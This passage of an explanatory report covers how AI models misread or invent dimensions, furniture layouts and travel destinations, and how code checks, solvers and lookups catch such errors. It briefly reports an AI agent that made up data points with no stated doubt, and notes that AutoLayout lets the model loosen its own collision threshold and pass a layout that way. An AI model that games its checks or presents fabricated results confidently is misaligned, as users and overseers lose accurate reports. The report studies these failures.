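A model's prior can override what is in the image. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the time as 10:10 for 73% of the real clock photographs they tested it on. Clocks in advertisements usually show 10:10, and such images may have been common in the model's training data. A smaller model from the same family gave too many multiples of ten. Both patterns resemble the repeated dimensions in Miura's generated rooms, except that here the images showed the correct values.

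Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (2025) noticed the same thing with floor plans while designing *Blueprint-Bench*, which compares plans drawn by models with the real ones. They first tried using language models to extract the rooms and rank them by size, but the models often ranked the living room largest when it wasn't. The researchers presume that the models had too strong a prior about which room should be largest. They didn't measure how often the error occurred, and the final version of the test uses ordinary code that counts the pixels in each room. In an unusual building, the unusual dimensions are the ones to check first.

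A model may also read part of a figure and invent the rest. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Idaho National Laboratory. Researchers testing software that simulates how hydrogen isotopes move through materials asked an AI agent to turn a published graph of measurements into numbers. The agent captured some of the complex trends but ignored some data points and made up others. It expressed no doubt about the result, and the researchers eventually had to digitise the figure by hand.

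Plotting the extracted numbers over the original graph can catch such errors, because it shows which points lie off the curve and which parts of the curve have no points.

### Quoting the drawing and rereading it

A model should quote each dimension with its sheet, its location and the two points it runs between, so that a reader can find it in seconds. For the length of a hall, that might be "sheet 3, ground-floor plan, 14,200 mm from the inside face of the north wall to the inside face of the south wall". The end points matter because the same sheet may also show 14,800 mm between the outside faces.

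A model can invent the quotation too, so someone has to check that it appears in the drawing. Software can sometimes do this. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei, 2026) describes a system that turns structural plans into draft engineering models. When its vision-language model proposes a label for a beam, ordinary code accepts the label only if that exact text appears near the beam in the PDF. This doesn't work for a scan, which contains only an image of the text.

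A second reading can help when the drawing has no searchable text. The user or the software crops the drawing to the relevant part, including both ends of the dimension line, and asks for the distance in a new conversation. The request shouldn't contain the first answer, because a model asked "Is this 14,200 mm?" may just agree.

*Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this precaution. It tested whether six models could tell if an engineering drawing and a shaded image showed the same part. The models were right only 52% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and each was biased towards "yes" or "no". Asking them to reason step by step changed these biases but didn't remove them. Matching parts is harder than reading a number, so a yes-or-no question about a dimension may work better, but asking for the value avoids the bias towards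 "yes" or "no".

If the two readings differ, somebody needs to check the drawing. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that answers 10:10 for most clocks will probably do so twice. A second reading by a different model or a person is more independent. Li and colleagues used rereading to improve answers, so their results don't show how many errors comparing two readings would catch.

### Adding up a dimension chain

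Drawings often contain a check of their own. A *dimension chain* is a row of dimensions that together span a longer one. Suppose four grid lines divide one side of a hall into three bays. A model reads the bays as 3,000, 3,300 and 3,000 mm and the total as 9,600 mm:

3,000 + 3,300 + 3,000 = 9,300

9,600 − 9,300 = 300

The readings are inconsistent by 300 mm, but the sum doesn't show where the error is. Any of the bays could be 300 mm too short, or the total could be 300 mm too large. The model might also have left out something 300 mm wide, such as a wall.

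A second chain can locate the error. Some drawings also give running dimensions, which are all measured from the same starting point. If these are 3,000, 6,600 and 9,600 mm from line 1, subtracting each from the next gives the bays:

| Bay | Read from the first chain | Calculated from the running dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 2 | 3,000 mm | 3,000 mm |
| Lines 2 to 3 | 3,300 mm | 6,600 − 3,000 = 3,600 mm |
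| Lines 3 to 4 | 3,000 mm | 9,600 − 6,600 = 3,000 mm |

The simplest explanation is that the model misread 3,600 as 3,300 in the middle bay. If the 6,600 were wrong instead, the model would also have had to misread the third bay.

The drawing is still worth checking, because the drafter may have made the mistake and an accurate reading would repeat it. In another test at Idaho, the agent reproduced an omission from its source paper, and the researchers found the omission only through human review and testing.

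Adding up the bay lengths doesn't catch two errors that cancel out. If the model reads the bays as 3,300, 3,300 and 3,000 mm, the first is 300 mm too long and the second 300 mm too short, but the total is still 9,600 mm. The plan then puts line 2 in the wrong place, and a 3.2 m serving counter meant for the first bay will be 0.2 m too long. The total is also correct if the model reads the right lengths in the wrong order, such as 3,600, 3,000 and 3,000 mm, where the first two are swapped. Checking against the running dimensions catches both mistakes, because they put line 2 at 3,000 mm.

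The model should read the bays and the total in separate requests, and ordinary code should do the addition. If the model already has the total, it could fill in an illegible bay with whatever value makes the bays add up to it.

### Letting code measure the lines

If a drawing has no second chain, code can compare the printed dimensions with the lengths of the lines. Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei use this comparison to find a drawing's scale:

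scale = printed distance / length of the line on paper

A 60 mm line marked 6,000 mm gives a scale of 1:100. The program calculates the scale this way for every dimension it can match with a line, then takes the median. It discards any result too far from the median and averages the rest. The permitted difference is 1% of the median or four times the median absolute deviation, whichever is larger. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the results from their median. If the average is within 1.5% of a standard scale, the program uses that scale instead.

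In the hall, the three bays would measure 30, 36 and 30 mm on a 1:100 drawing. Misreading the middle bay as 3,300 mm gives a scale of 3,300/36 = 91.7, while the other two bays give 100. The median is 100 and the median absolute deviation is zero, so the permitted difference is 1, and the program would discard the 91.7. This identifies the misread bay without a second chain, and 36 mm at 1:100 gives the correct 3,600 mm.

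The two opposite errors are harder to catch this way. Readings of 3,300, 3,300 and 3,000 mm give scales of 110, 91.7 and 100. These results vary so much that the rule permits a difference of about 33 and discards none of them. Their average is 100.6, which the program would round to the correct 1:100. Its confidence is the share of results it keeps, so it would report 100% even though two of the three readings are wrong. With more dimensions on the sheet, the two errors would probably stand out. Otherwise, the code also has to compare each printed dimension with its own line once it has the scale.

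In this system, code does all the measuring, and the vision-language model interprets what code can't, such as whether a hatched band is a wall. At a scale of 1:100, an error of 0.3 m in the building is 3 mm on paper, which is hard to judge from a shrunken image. The model can change the plan only by proposing one of twelve types of change, which code checks and the model reviews in a second request.

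The program found the scale to within 0.1% on all 50 test plans. But the researchers generated those plans with the same software as the ones they used to develop the rules, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on other people's drawings. They also deliberately damaged some detected layouts to test whether the model could help repair them. The system corrected a wrong scale in all nine trials, but fully repaired the beams and other members in only five of nine. With scans, the model has to read the bay dimensions itself, and Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei acknowledge that a plausible misreading may pass their checks.

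Measuring lines works only if the drawing is to scale. A drafter may change a printed dimension without moving the line, and the printed number is then usually the one to follow. Photographs taken at an angle also distort lengths, so a mismatch is a reason to look again but doesn't prove a misreading.

If the program finds no usable dimensions, it assumes a scale of 1:100 and flags this assumption by recording a confidence of zero and marking the scale for review.

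## Layouts that do not fit the stated room

A plan can use the right dimensions and still not fit the room. Suppose a user states that a bedroom is 4.0 m by 3.0 m and lists the furniture with its sizes. The model doesn't need to invent any dimensions, and it can propose where the furniture goes. But if it puts the bed partly through a wall, its claim that everything fits is false. This is a calculation error rather than an invented detail, and code can find it without a drawing or a visit to the room.

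### Sixteen thousand questions about known rooms

*FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models calculate with a room's dimensions when given all of them. The researchers gave 15 models text descriptions of 2,000 furnished rooms, with coordinates in metres for every wall, door, window and object. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,800 of the rooms, and the other 200 came from 3D scenes made by people. The researchers asked eight types of question about each room, 16,000 questions in all, and used code to calculate the correct answers. In the main test, the models had no tools and had to do all the arithmetic in their written replies.

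A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the true value, or within 5% for free floor area. These tolerances are reasonable for testing a model but loose for furnishing a room. Over a distance of 3 m, a 2% error is 6 cm, which can be enough to keep a wardrobe from fitting in its alcove.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 600 bedrooms.

| Question | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-120b |
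|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are two objects' centres? | 96.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| In what direction is one object from another? | 90.2 | 88.0 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 98.2 |
| Which objects are on the line between two others? | 74.8 | 57.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 92.5 |
| How far can an object slide before it touches something? | 55.5 | 71.0 | 77.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| Would an object of a given size fit? | 59.8 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
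| How much floor is free? | 31.2 | 2.7 | 50.5 | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| How large is the largest empty rectangle? | 6.8 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 61.2 | 30.3 |
| What route keeps 15 cm away from the furniture? | 52.2 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 52.0 | 57.8 |

All five models could measure the distance between two objects, but they did much worse on the questions a planner needs to answer, which depend on all the furniture at once. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did only about 10 points better than guessing when asked whether another object would fit, a yes-or-no question for which about half the correct answers were "yes". No model found a clear route in more than 58.2% of bedrooms. On whether the route stayed close to the shortest one, the best model scored 47.7%.

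OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had the highest average score across all rooms and questions, at 75%. GPT-5 scored 65%, and the weakest model scored 30%. Limits on reply length lowered some scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its limit in half its answers, and GPT-5 had a lower limit than the other models. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a better guide to which calculations are hard than to how current models would score.

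Many errors in the free floor area occurred because the models subtracted each object's area separately. If a chair stood partly under a desk, they subtracted the shared floor twice. GPT-4.1 answered 93.2% of the questions about free floor area correctly in kitchens, where few objects overlap, and 31.2% in bedrooms.

A model's prior assumptions about objects can also cause errors when the model is given every dimension. In one test on the rooms made by people, Rodionov and colleagues swapped the objects' names, for example calling the bed a chair, but left the coordinates unchanged. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on the sliding question fell from 60.5% to 40.0%. They suggest that models sometimes looked for an object that matched the name instead of using the coordinates given for it.

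### Letting the model write code

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and let it write and run its own Python programs. The table shows its percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Rooms made by people, no code | With code | Generated rooms, no code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 56.0 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| Direction | 55.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 99.0 |
| Objects on a line | 46.5 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
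| Sliding | 47.0 | 83.5 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Whether an object fits | 64.5 | 95.0 | 65.0 | 92.5 |
| Free floor | 16.0 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 28.5 |
| Largest rectangle | 7.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| Clear route | 25.0 | 12.5 | 51.0 | 34.0 |

Using code removed most of the errors in distances and in whether an object would fit. Results improved most for the rooms made by people, because their furniture has irregular outlines and the model often miscalculated the centres without code. But GPT-4.1 found fewer clear routes with code than without it.

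Python did the arithmetic correctly, but the model sometimes wrote the wrong program. In one room, a dishwasher could slide 1.96 m, but GPT-4.1's code returned zero because it counted touching another object as a collision. A planning service should run the same tested program on every layout instead of asking the model to write a new one each time.

### Layouts that Gemini got wrong

Rodionov and colleagues needed such a program to build their own test. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated empty rooms and then furnished them, following instructions to keep objects apart and leave space to walk. A set of rules written as code then rejected about a third of the layouts.

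The rules rejected a layout if objects overlapped, if furniture stood in the space a door needs to open, or if a fridge or oven stood away from the walls. They allowed overlaps between some pairs, such as a lamp and a bedside table or a chair and a desk. They also rejected rooms with windows on opposite walls, which are uncommon but possible, so the one-third may include layouts that were physically possible. The researchers wrote the rules to catch faults they had noticed in Gemini's layouts, so the layouts that passed may have other faults.

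### The geometric check

A full geometric check covers containment, overlap, clearance and a route to the door. The room is *W* wide and *D* deep, with the origin at its south-west corner. An object has width *w*, depth *d* and centre (*x*, *y*), and its sides are parallel to the walls.

The object is inside the room if:

w/2 ≤ x ≤ W − w/2

d/2 ≤ y ≤ D − d/2

For two objects, the code calculates how far they overlap in each direction:

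overlap in x = min(x₁ + w₁/2, x₂ + w₂/2) − max(x₁ − w₁/2, x₂ − w₂/2)

overlap in y = min(y₁ + d₁/2, y₂ + d₂/2) − max(y₁ − d₁/2, y₂ − d₂/2)

If both results are positive, the objects overlap, and their product is the shared area. If either is zero or negative, the objects are at most touching, which is allowed. The code should ignore overlaps smaller than about 1 mm, because computers store most decimals with tiny rounding errors.

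The code checks clearance with the same formulas. It adds an invisible rectangle for each space that has to stay empty, such as the floor in front of a wardrobe, and tests whether the rectangle lies inside the room and whether any furniture overlaps it.

A layout can pass these three tests and still block the way to the door. The village hall in the invented plan is 8 m wide, so a row of 16 chairs, each 0.5 m wide, fills its full width. The chairs are inside the hall and don't overlap, but they leave no aisle, so anyone on the far side of the row has to climb over it to reach the door.

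To find such faults, the code divides the floor into small squares, perhaps 10 cm wide. It marks a square as blocked if its centre is less than half a person's width from a wall or a piece of furniture. Starting inside the door, it spreads from each free square to its free neighbours until it can't go any further. If it hasn't reached the floor beside the bed, nobody can walk there from the door. Rodionov and colleagues required only 15 cm between the route and the furniture because larger margins would have ruled out many usable routes in small rooms, but someone in a wheelchair would need much more.

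These formulas also work for an object turned by 90 degrees if you swap its width and depth. Other angles and irregular shapes need more general software, but the four tests stay the same. The code also needs a list of permitted overlaps, or it will report every chair pushed under a table as an error.

### One repair can cause another fault

Suppose the bedroom is 4.0 m wide and 3.0 m deep, with a door in the north wall between 2.0 m and 2.8 m from the west wall. A model puts a bed 2.0 m by 1.6 m at (3.2, 1.0) and a wardrobe 1.2 m by 0.6 m at (2.4, 1.7). The wardrobe opens to the south and needs 0.7 m of free floor in front of it.

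The largest permitted *x* for the bed is 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0, so at 3.2 it goes 0.2 m through the east wall. The bed extends from 2.2 to 4.2 m in *x* and from 0.2 to 1.8 m in *y*. The wardrobe extends from 1.8 to 3.0 m and from 1.4 to 2.0 m. They overlap by:

(3.0 − 2.2) × (1.8 − 1.4) = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 m²

The obvious repair is to move the bed 0.2 m west. It is then inside the room, but it covers more of the wardrobe:

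(3.0 − 2.0) × (1.8 − 1.4) = 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 m²

Moving the wardrobe to the north wall removes this overlap but blocks the door, which needs a clear 0.8 m by 0.8 m square. The table lists the repairs in order, up to the point where the layout passes.

| Layout | Bed beyond the wall | Bed and wardrobe overlap | Door space blocked | Free depth in front of the wardrobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 0.2 m | 0.32 m² | None | None |
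| Bed moved to (3.0, 1.0) | None | 0.40 m² | None | None |
| Wardrobe moved to (2.4, 2.7) | None | None | 0.48 m² | 0.6 m |
| Wardrobe moved to (3.4, 2.7) | None | None | None | 0.6 m |
| Bed moved to (3.0, 0.8) | None | None | None | 0.8 m |

The software has to rerun every test after every change. If it had rerun only the failed test after each move, it would have approved a layout with the wardrobe in front of the door. The last layout also passes the route test for a person 0.6 m wide, because the gap between the bed and the wardrobe is 0.8 m.

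### A solver that places the objects

One way to avoid these mistakes is to have the model decide how objects should relate to each other and leave the coordinates to a *solver*, a program that searches for positions satisfying a set of conditions. *Co-DSL* (Jones, Wu and Agrawala, 2026) describes such a system. A user and a model first build a library of arrangements, such as two sofas around a television. For each new request, the model selects the relevant ones, and the solver tries to satisfy them all.

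Each arrangement comes with code to test it and code to move the objects towards it. The solver moves objects only for arrangements that fail their test, so it is less likely to disturb the others. It then tests every arrangement again, because turning a sofa towards the television may pull it out of line with the wall. It repeats this until every test passes or the layout stops improving. If several attempts fail, the system sends the model a list of the arrangements it couldn't satisfy. The model then revises the program it wrote to combine them, while still following the user's request.

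The system used GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, to generate 120 living rooms, bedrooms and dining areas. Depending on the type of room, 95% to 100% of the layouts had every object inside the room, supported and not overlapping another object. In PSDL, an earlier system, the model writes a program to place the objects and other code corrects its errors. With GPT-5.5, 63% of PSDL's layouts met these conditions, so more than a third were physically impossible. The corrections sometimes made a crowded layout worse, for example by scattering the cutlery off a dining table.

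The figures for Co-DSL depend on libraries that an expert built, which took just under 10 minutes per arrangement on average. The basic tests don't cover door clearance or walking routes, so faults in these count only if an arrangement in the library includes a test for them.

*AutoLayout* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2025) used a different solver to arrange objects on tables. GPT-4o described the layout, gave each object a rough position and listed relations such as "the fork is left of the plate". A genetic algorithm then started with 2,000 candidate layouts, kept the better half, and combined and randomly altered them for up to 100 rounds.

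AutoLayout scored 98.7% both for avoiding collisions and for keeping objects within bounds. Three earlier systems scored 74% to 81% for collisions and 73% to 83% for bounds. The collision score is the share of object pairs that don't collide, so a layout can score well and still contain a collision. For example, six objects form 15 pairs, so a layout with one colliding pair scores 14/15, or 93%.

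When Chen and colleagues removed AutoLayout's checks on its own layouts in a separate comparison, the collision score fell from 99.7% to 81.3% and the boundary score from 99.4% to 83.3%. One weakness of the design is that when a layout fails, the model is allowed to change the solver's thresholds, including the one for recognising a collision. It could therefore pass by loosening the test instead of fixing the layout. The published scores aren't inflated this way, because separate code with a fixed threshold calculated them.

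The code counts a collision only if the volume two objects share is more than 1% of the volume they occupy together. It would therefore miss a small object entirely inside one with at least 100 times its volume.

A layout is also easier to fit into a room if it omits some of the requested objects. Holodeck, one of the earlier systems, omitted 36% of them on average. A plan for the village hall could pass every geometric test with only 60 chairs for 80 people, so the code should also count the objects and compare the total with the request.

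### Returning errors to the model

The model can also set the coordinates itself and correct them when code reports an error. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general version of this approach for planning, called LLM-Modulo. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining a language model with external critics, verifiers and human input.

Lee and colleagues add a distinction between hard rules, which a plan must never break, and soft preferences, which allow some flexibility. Their system checks hard rules with formal verification software and uses a language model to judge soft preferences. In the bedroom, keeping the bed inside the walls is a hard rule, while making the room feel cosy is a soft preference that no formula can check.

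Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, measured how much such a loop helps. For each request, a user labelled about ten generated rooms as acceptable or not. GPT-5.4 then wrote 50 checking programs, using ready-made functions for distances, intersections and the direction an object faces. Any of these programs might be wrong, so the system combined their votes, giving more weight to the reliable ones.

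The researchers generated 25 rooms for each of five requests, with up to ten attempts per room, and asked a person whether each room met its request.

| Feedback to the model | Rooms the person accepted | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 looking at a picture of the room | 40.8% | 2.9 |
| Checking programs, pass or fail only | 65.6% | 6.4 |
| Checking programs, with reasons | 89.6% | 2.2 |

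Giving the model reasons for a failure raised the acceptance rate and cut the number of attempts by about two-thirds. A message that the bed goes 0.2 m through the east wall identifies what to change, which "fail" does not. Specific feedback also worked better than general feedback in HEAL's tests with absent objects. The acceptance rate and number of attempts depend on one person's judgement of five requests, which took into account the room's style as well as its geometry.

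Retrying cannot fit furniture into a room that is too small. Code can sometimes prove that the room is too small, for example when the objects that stand on the floor have a larger total area than the floor. In other cases, repeated failure is only a sign that the request may be impossible. The system should then report that it found no layout, rather than return its least bad attempt as a finished plan.

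### Language models as judges

Asking a second model whether a layout fits is easier than writing a geometric check, but much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared their checking programs with four models (GPT-5.4, LLaVA, Gemma 4 and Qwen3). The models judged rooms from either the coordinates or a picture from above, and the researchers combined the models' votes in the same four ways as the programs' votes.

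They scored both methods with F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of accepted layouts that are sound, and *recall* is the share of sound layouts that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across 13 room requests, the model judges had F1 scores between 0.11 and 0.49, depending on the input and how the researchers combined the votes. The checking programs scored between 0.77 and 0.84. Many of the model judges' scores were below 0.38, which is what a judge would score by accepting every layout if 23.4% were sound, as in the test without feedback. Such a judge would have a precision of 0.234 and a recall of 1.

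The judges wrongly rejected some layouts and wrongly accepted others. For a student room with two beds, they rejected two layouts that the user had accepted. They accepted two others in which wardrobes intersected chairs and a desk intersected the bedside tables. For a dining room, they often accepted tables where the chairs didn't face the long sides as the request required.

The comparison may favour the programs, because GPT-5.4 wrote them after seeing the user's labelled examples and notes. Three of the four judges were also probably weaker than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 didn't do well as a judge either. For one of the five requests, the person accepted only 12% of the rooms produced with its feedback, compared with 14% of those produced with no feedback. GPT-5.4 was far more useful for writing geometric checks than for judging layouts by eye.

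### Training on the results of a check

A developer can also use the check during training, so that the model makes fewer errors. Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for whole flats, where the model arranges rooms instead of furniture. They first trained Llama-3.3-70B on real floor plans. Then the model wrote four plans for each request, code scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

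A plan with overlapping rooms scored zero, as did one that the code couldn't read. Otherwise, the score was:

reward = ½ × (connection score + area score)

The reward is the average of a connection score and an area score, or zero if any two rooms overlap. The connection score is 1 if the doors link exactly the rooms the user asked for. The area score is 1 minus the relative error in the total area, with a minimum of zero. If the user asks for 100 m² and the plan has 95 m² with the right connections and no overlaps, the reward is ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975.

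The researchers tested the model on flats with eight rooms, a size they had left out of its training. For each request, they generated ten plans and kept the one with the least overlap. When the model had three examples in the prompt and no extra training, 51% of the selected plans still contained an overlap. Training on real plans reduced this to 37%, and training on the reward reduced it to 13%.

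The researchers kept the plan with the least overlap from ten attempts, so the 13% is the share of requests for which all ten attempts had an overlap. A single attempt had an overlap 26% of the time, so if the attempts had been independent, all ten would have failed for about one request in 700,000. Instead, the failures were concentrated in particular requests, and even with 100 attempts, every plan had an overlap for 10% of requests. The requests came from real flats, so a solution should have existed. For these cases, a solver or specific feedback is more likely to help than asking again.

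The training also mainly improved what the reward measured. The reward covered total area but not the area of each room, and the average error in room areas rose from 8% to 10%. Lara and colleagues warn that their rewards don't cover daylight, accessibility, escape routes or building codes, so a plan with a perfect score may still be unusable.

### A good fit in an invented room

A geometric check can pass a layout that won't fit if the room dimensions it uses are wrong. The repaired bedroom layout fits a room of exactly 4.0 m by 3.0 m. The bed, the space in front of the wardrobe and the wardrobe take 1.6 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.9 m of the depth, which leaves only 0.1 m to spare. The width has no spare space, because the wardrobe fills the 1.2 m between the door and the east wall. If that wall is 5 cm closer than the user thought, the wardrobe will stick out in front of the door.

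If the user never gave the room's dimensions, the code might take them from the model's reply, and the village hall plan would then pass. A solver would make the invented dimensions harder to notice, because it can arrange the chairs neatly in whatever hall the model describes.

The software should therefore accept *W* and *D* only from the user, a cited drawing or another traceable source. If the model assumed them, the result should read "fits if the room is 4.0 m by 3.0 m", and the user should measure the room before buying the wardrobe.

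## Places and distances in travel plans

An itinerary can leave enough time for every drive and still send people to a place that doesn't exist. Travellers can look up a named place before they leave, which makes it easier to check than the depth of an unnamed hall in a seating plan. But a search may not reveal the error, because a web page can also recommend an invented place, as one did with an attraction in Tasmania.

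### Hot springs in Weldborough

In July 2025, the Tasmania Tours website published "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026", which included the nonexistent Weldborough Hot Springs in the forests of north-east Tasmania. The article called the springs a "tranquil haven" and a "favourite" among hikers (Ralphs, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, CNN, January 2026) and described its pools as "rich in therapeutic minerals" (Great Walks, *Tour website's AI sends visitors to Tassie hotspots that don't exist*, 2026). Weldborough is a real town about 110 km from Launceston, but it has no hot springs, and the local river is so cold that people who search it for sapphires and tin wear wetsuits.

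Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, told Ralphs that people began asking about the springs in September. A couple of calls grew to about five a day, with two or three people turning up at the hotel. A group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to find the springs, according to Saueurs in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*. The New Daily's *Tourists flock to Tasmanian hot springs, only to find an AI hallucination* (2026) reported "hundreds" of visitors. Probert's figures could add up to hundreds over a few months, but they are her recollection of a busy period rather than a count.

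The article gave no directions, so visitors asked at the hotel. We Are Explorers reported that Probert looked into why people kept asking and found the website. According to Your Mileage May Vary's *AI Invented a Hot Spring. Tourists Actually Went Looking for It* (2026), the hotel posted on Facebook on 21 January 2026 that it had spoken to Scott Hennessey, whose company runs Tasmania Tours, and that he was "not a bot". Hennessey told the Australian broadcaster ABC that "our AI has messed up completely". He had outsourced the company's marketing to a third party that used AI. He normally reviewed each post, but this one went out while he was abroad. The company has since deleted the article.

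The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026) lists the AI system as unknown, so we don't know what instructions it received. The title may have contributed to the error by requiring seven hot springs, much as a required form field led models to invent an answer in Usman's experiment. The list included the real springs at Hastings, but also Liaweenee, which it described as the coldest place in Australia.

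### The Sacred Canyon of Humantay

In 2025, the BBC reported that two tourists in Peru had planned to hike without a guide to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist. The story came from Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs a trekking company there. He said he overheard the tourists discussing their trip, and they showed him a screenshot with a vivid description of the canyon. Punkufer's *Zbog AI-a smo zapeli na vrhu planine*, a Croatian article based on the BBC's, quotes him as saying that the name combined two places that had no connection to the one described. The tourists had paid to get to a country road near Mollepata, with no real destination.

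The two places were probably the Sacred Valley and Lake Humantay, which both appear in a visitors' guide to Cusco on gob.pe, the Peruvian government's website.

Gongora Meza warned that people who rely on a program like ChatGPT could find themselves at 4,000 m without oxygen or a phone signal. He was describing a risk, not what had happened to these tourists. The danger is realistic in the area, since the real lake is at about 4,200 m and TreXperience's *Laguna Humantay*, a brochure for guided day trips, lists oxygen and a satellite phone among the equipment.

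Some retellings blur that difference. The OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru*, an AI-generated summary in an incident database, refers to tourists "being stranded in remote areas". Bodog's *Bad travel advice from AI*, an article that several news sites carried, claims the trip would have left the pair stuck at 4,000 m.

The blogger fialka asked the BBC journalist for evidence of the story. According to *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, the journalist replied that it rested on the guide's first-hand experience and that the guide had supplied no further proof. So it is well documented that Gongora Meza gave this account, but his word is the only evidence for the tourists, their payment and the screenshot. Fialka suspects that he embellished the story to promote his business, but offers no evidence.

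### Real surroundings, invented centre

Both attractions were invented, but their surroundings were real. Weldborough exists, and a driver who checked the route from Launceston would have found nothing wrong with it. Humantay is a real name in a region with real mountain walks. In a third case, which Bodog retells from the travel site The Points Guy, a writer asked ChatGPT for ideas for a magic-themed trip, and it recommended a nonexistent restaurant in the centre of Lisbon where magicians supposedly performed.

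Supporting details make such a place more credible, but they aren't evidence that it exists. Hot springs often contain minerals, so a model can add minerals to any hot spring it invents, just as Gemini gave its imaginary church plan a nave and a font. It is more useful to check details that only a real place can have, such as an entrance that someone can drive to or a telephone that someone answers. The Weldborough article left out directions, the detail a visitor would have needed most.

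### What itinerary benchmarks measure

Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher, told Ralphs that 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes, but the article doesn't name the research behind this figure. Benchmarks give more specific results, although most test whether a place is in a database, not whether it exists.

*TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 703 requests for trips in China. The models had to choose from a database of 5,622 attractions and more than 500,000 hotels and restaurants. A plan counted as feasible if it used only what was in the database and included every essential, such as a hotel. The researchers also compared the average distance between consecutive stops in the plans with that in real itineraries.

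| | Feasible plans | Distance between stops, relative to real itineraries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, planning in separate steps | 97.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 3.8 |

By this test, at most 3.4% of GPT-4o's plans contained a place from outside the database, and some of those places may have been real. *ItinBench* (2026) calls such places "out of pool" and notes that a model may know them from its training data. Shen and colleagues had also removed hotels and restaurants without a price, category or rating, so a plan could fail for choosing a real restaurant with no rating.

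Distances were a more consistent problem. Even GPT-4o put consecutive stops more than three times as far apart as real itineraries did. The researchers calculated these distances from coordinates, so they measure how inefficient the models' routes were, not whether the models stated false distances.

Newer models may do better at this. In *ROAM*, Ye and Lin (2026) compared their planning system with DeepSeek V4 Flash alone on travel plans for four Chinese cities. The model's plans averaged 633 m of travel per stop, with driving weighted less than walking, slightly below the full system's 677 m. They attribute this to the model's shorter plans, which had 19 stops over three days instead of 27 or 28.

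When Ye and Lin removed the step that repairs the schedule from their own system, roughly 30% of attractions were scheduled outside their opening hours. The system had ordered those stops by distance, so this isn't an error rate for language models. It shows that an efficient route through real places can still include visits when those places are closed.

Language models can give impossible travel times between cities. *Iti-Validator* (2025) describes an itinerary in which GPT-4o-mini, an older model, allowed 8 hours for a flight from Tokyo to Dubai, about 3 hours too few. One of the models tested averaged 3.90 timing errors per six-city trip, which has only five legs. Models also allowed too much time, as in one itinerary that set aside about four days to get from Frankfurt to Cairo.

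Elmahallawy and Eldawy (2026), in *CRAFT*, wrote 1,600 requests for drives in California and adapted another 1,000 from an earlier benchmark. In one condition, a model had to give the name, address and type of each stop without any tools, and the researchers looked up each stop with Google's services. In their own system, the model only translates the request into code, and ordinary software searches the road network. This system answered up to 93% of the main requests correctly, compared with at most 42% for the two alternatives, one of which was the model alone. These scores cover everything the user asked for, such as the order of the stops and the range of an electric car. The researchers grouped invented stops with software crashes and timeouts, so the scores don't show how many places the models made up.

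### Looking up the place

The first check is to find each place on a reliable map or in a *gazetteer*, an official list of place names and their locations. The name, type of place and location must all match the plan.

A match on only some of these can be misleading. Elmahallawy and Eldawy accepted the nearest place of the right type within 200 m of the model's address. That is reasonable if the driver needs any pharmacy, but on a busy street it could match an invented restaurant to a real one next door. Ye and Lin matched names with a common similarity score that is perfect if one name contains every word of the other, so "Weldborough Hot Springs" would be a perfect match for "Weldborough".

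The location matters even if the place is real. Rangers on Mount Shasta in California met a man with an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain, as High Country News reported in *Using AI to plan backcountry trips Is getting people into big trouble* (2026). (The same article gives no sign that AI has made rescues more common. The Mount Shasta office expects an average year, and calls in Wyoming have fallen.)

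A missing gazetteer or map entry is stronger evidence against some places than others. A gazetteer may well omit a new café, but a hot spring popular with hikers ought to be on a map. A model asked whether a place exists can also be wrong, either by accepting an invented place or by rejecting a real one. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these two errors, using the examples of an invented café in Beijing and a real library there.

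### Checking distances and opening hours

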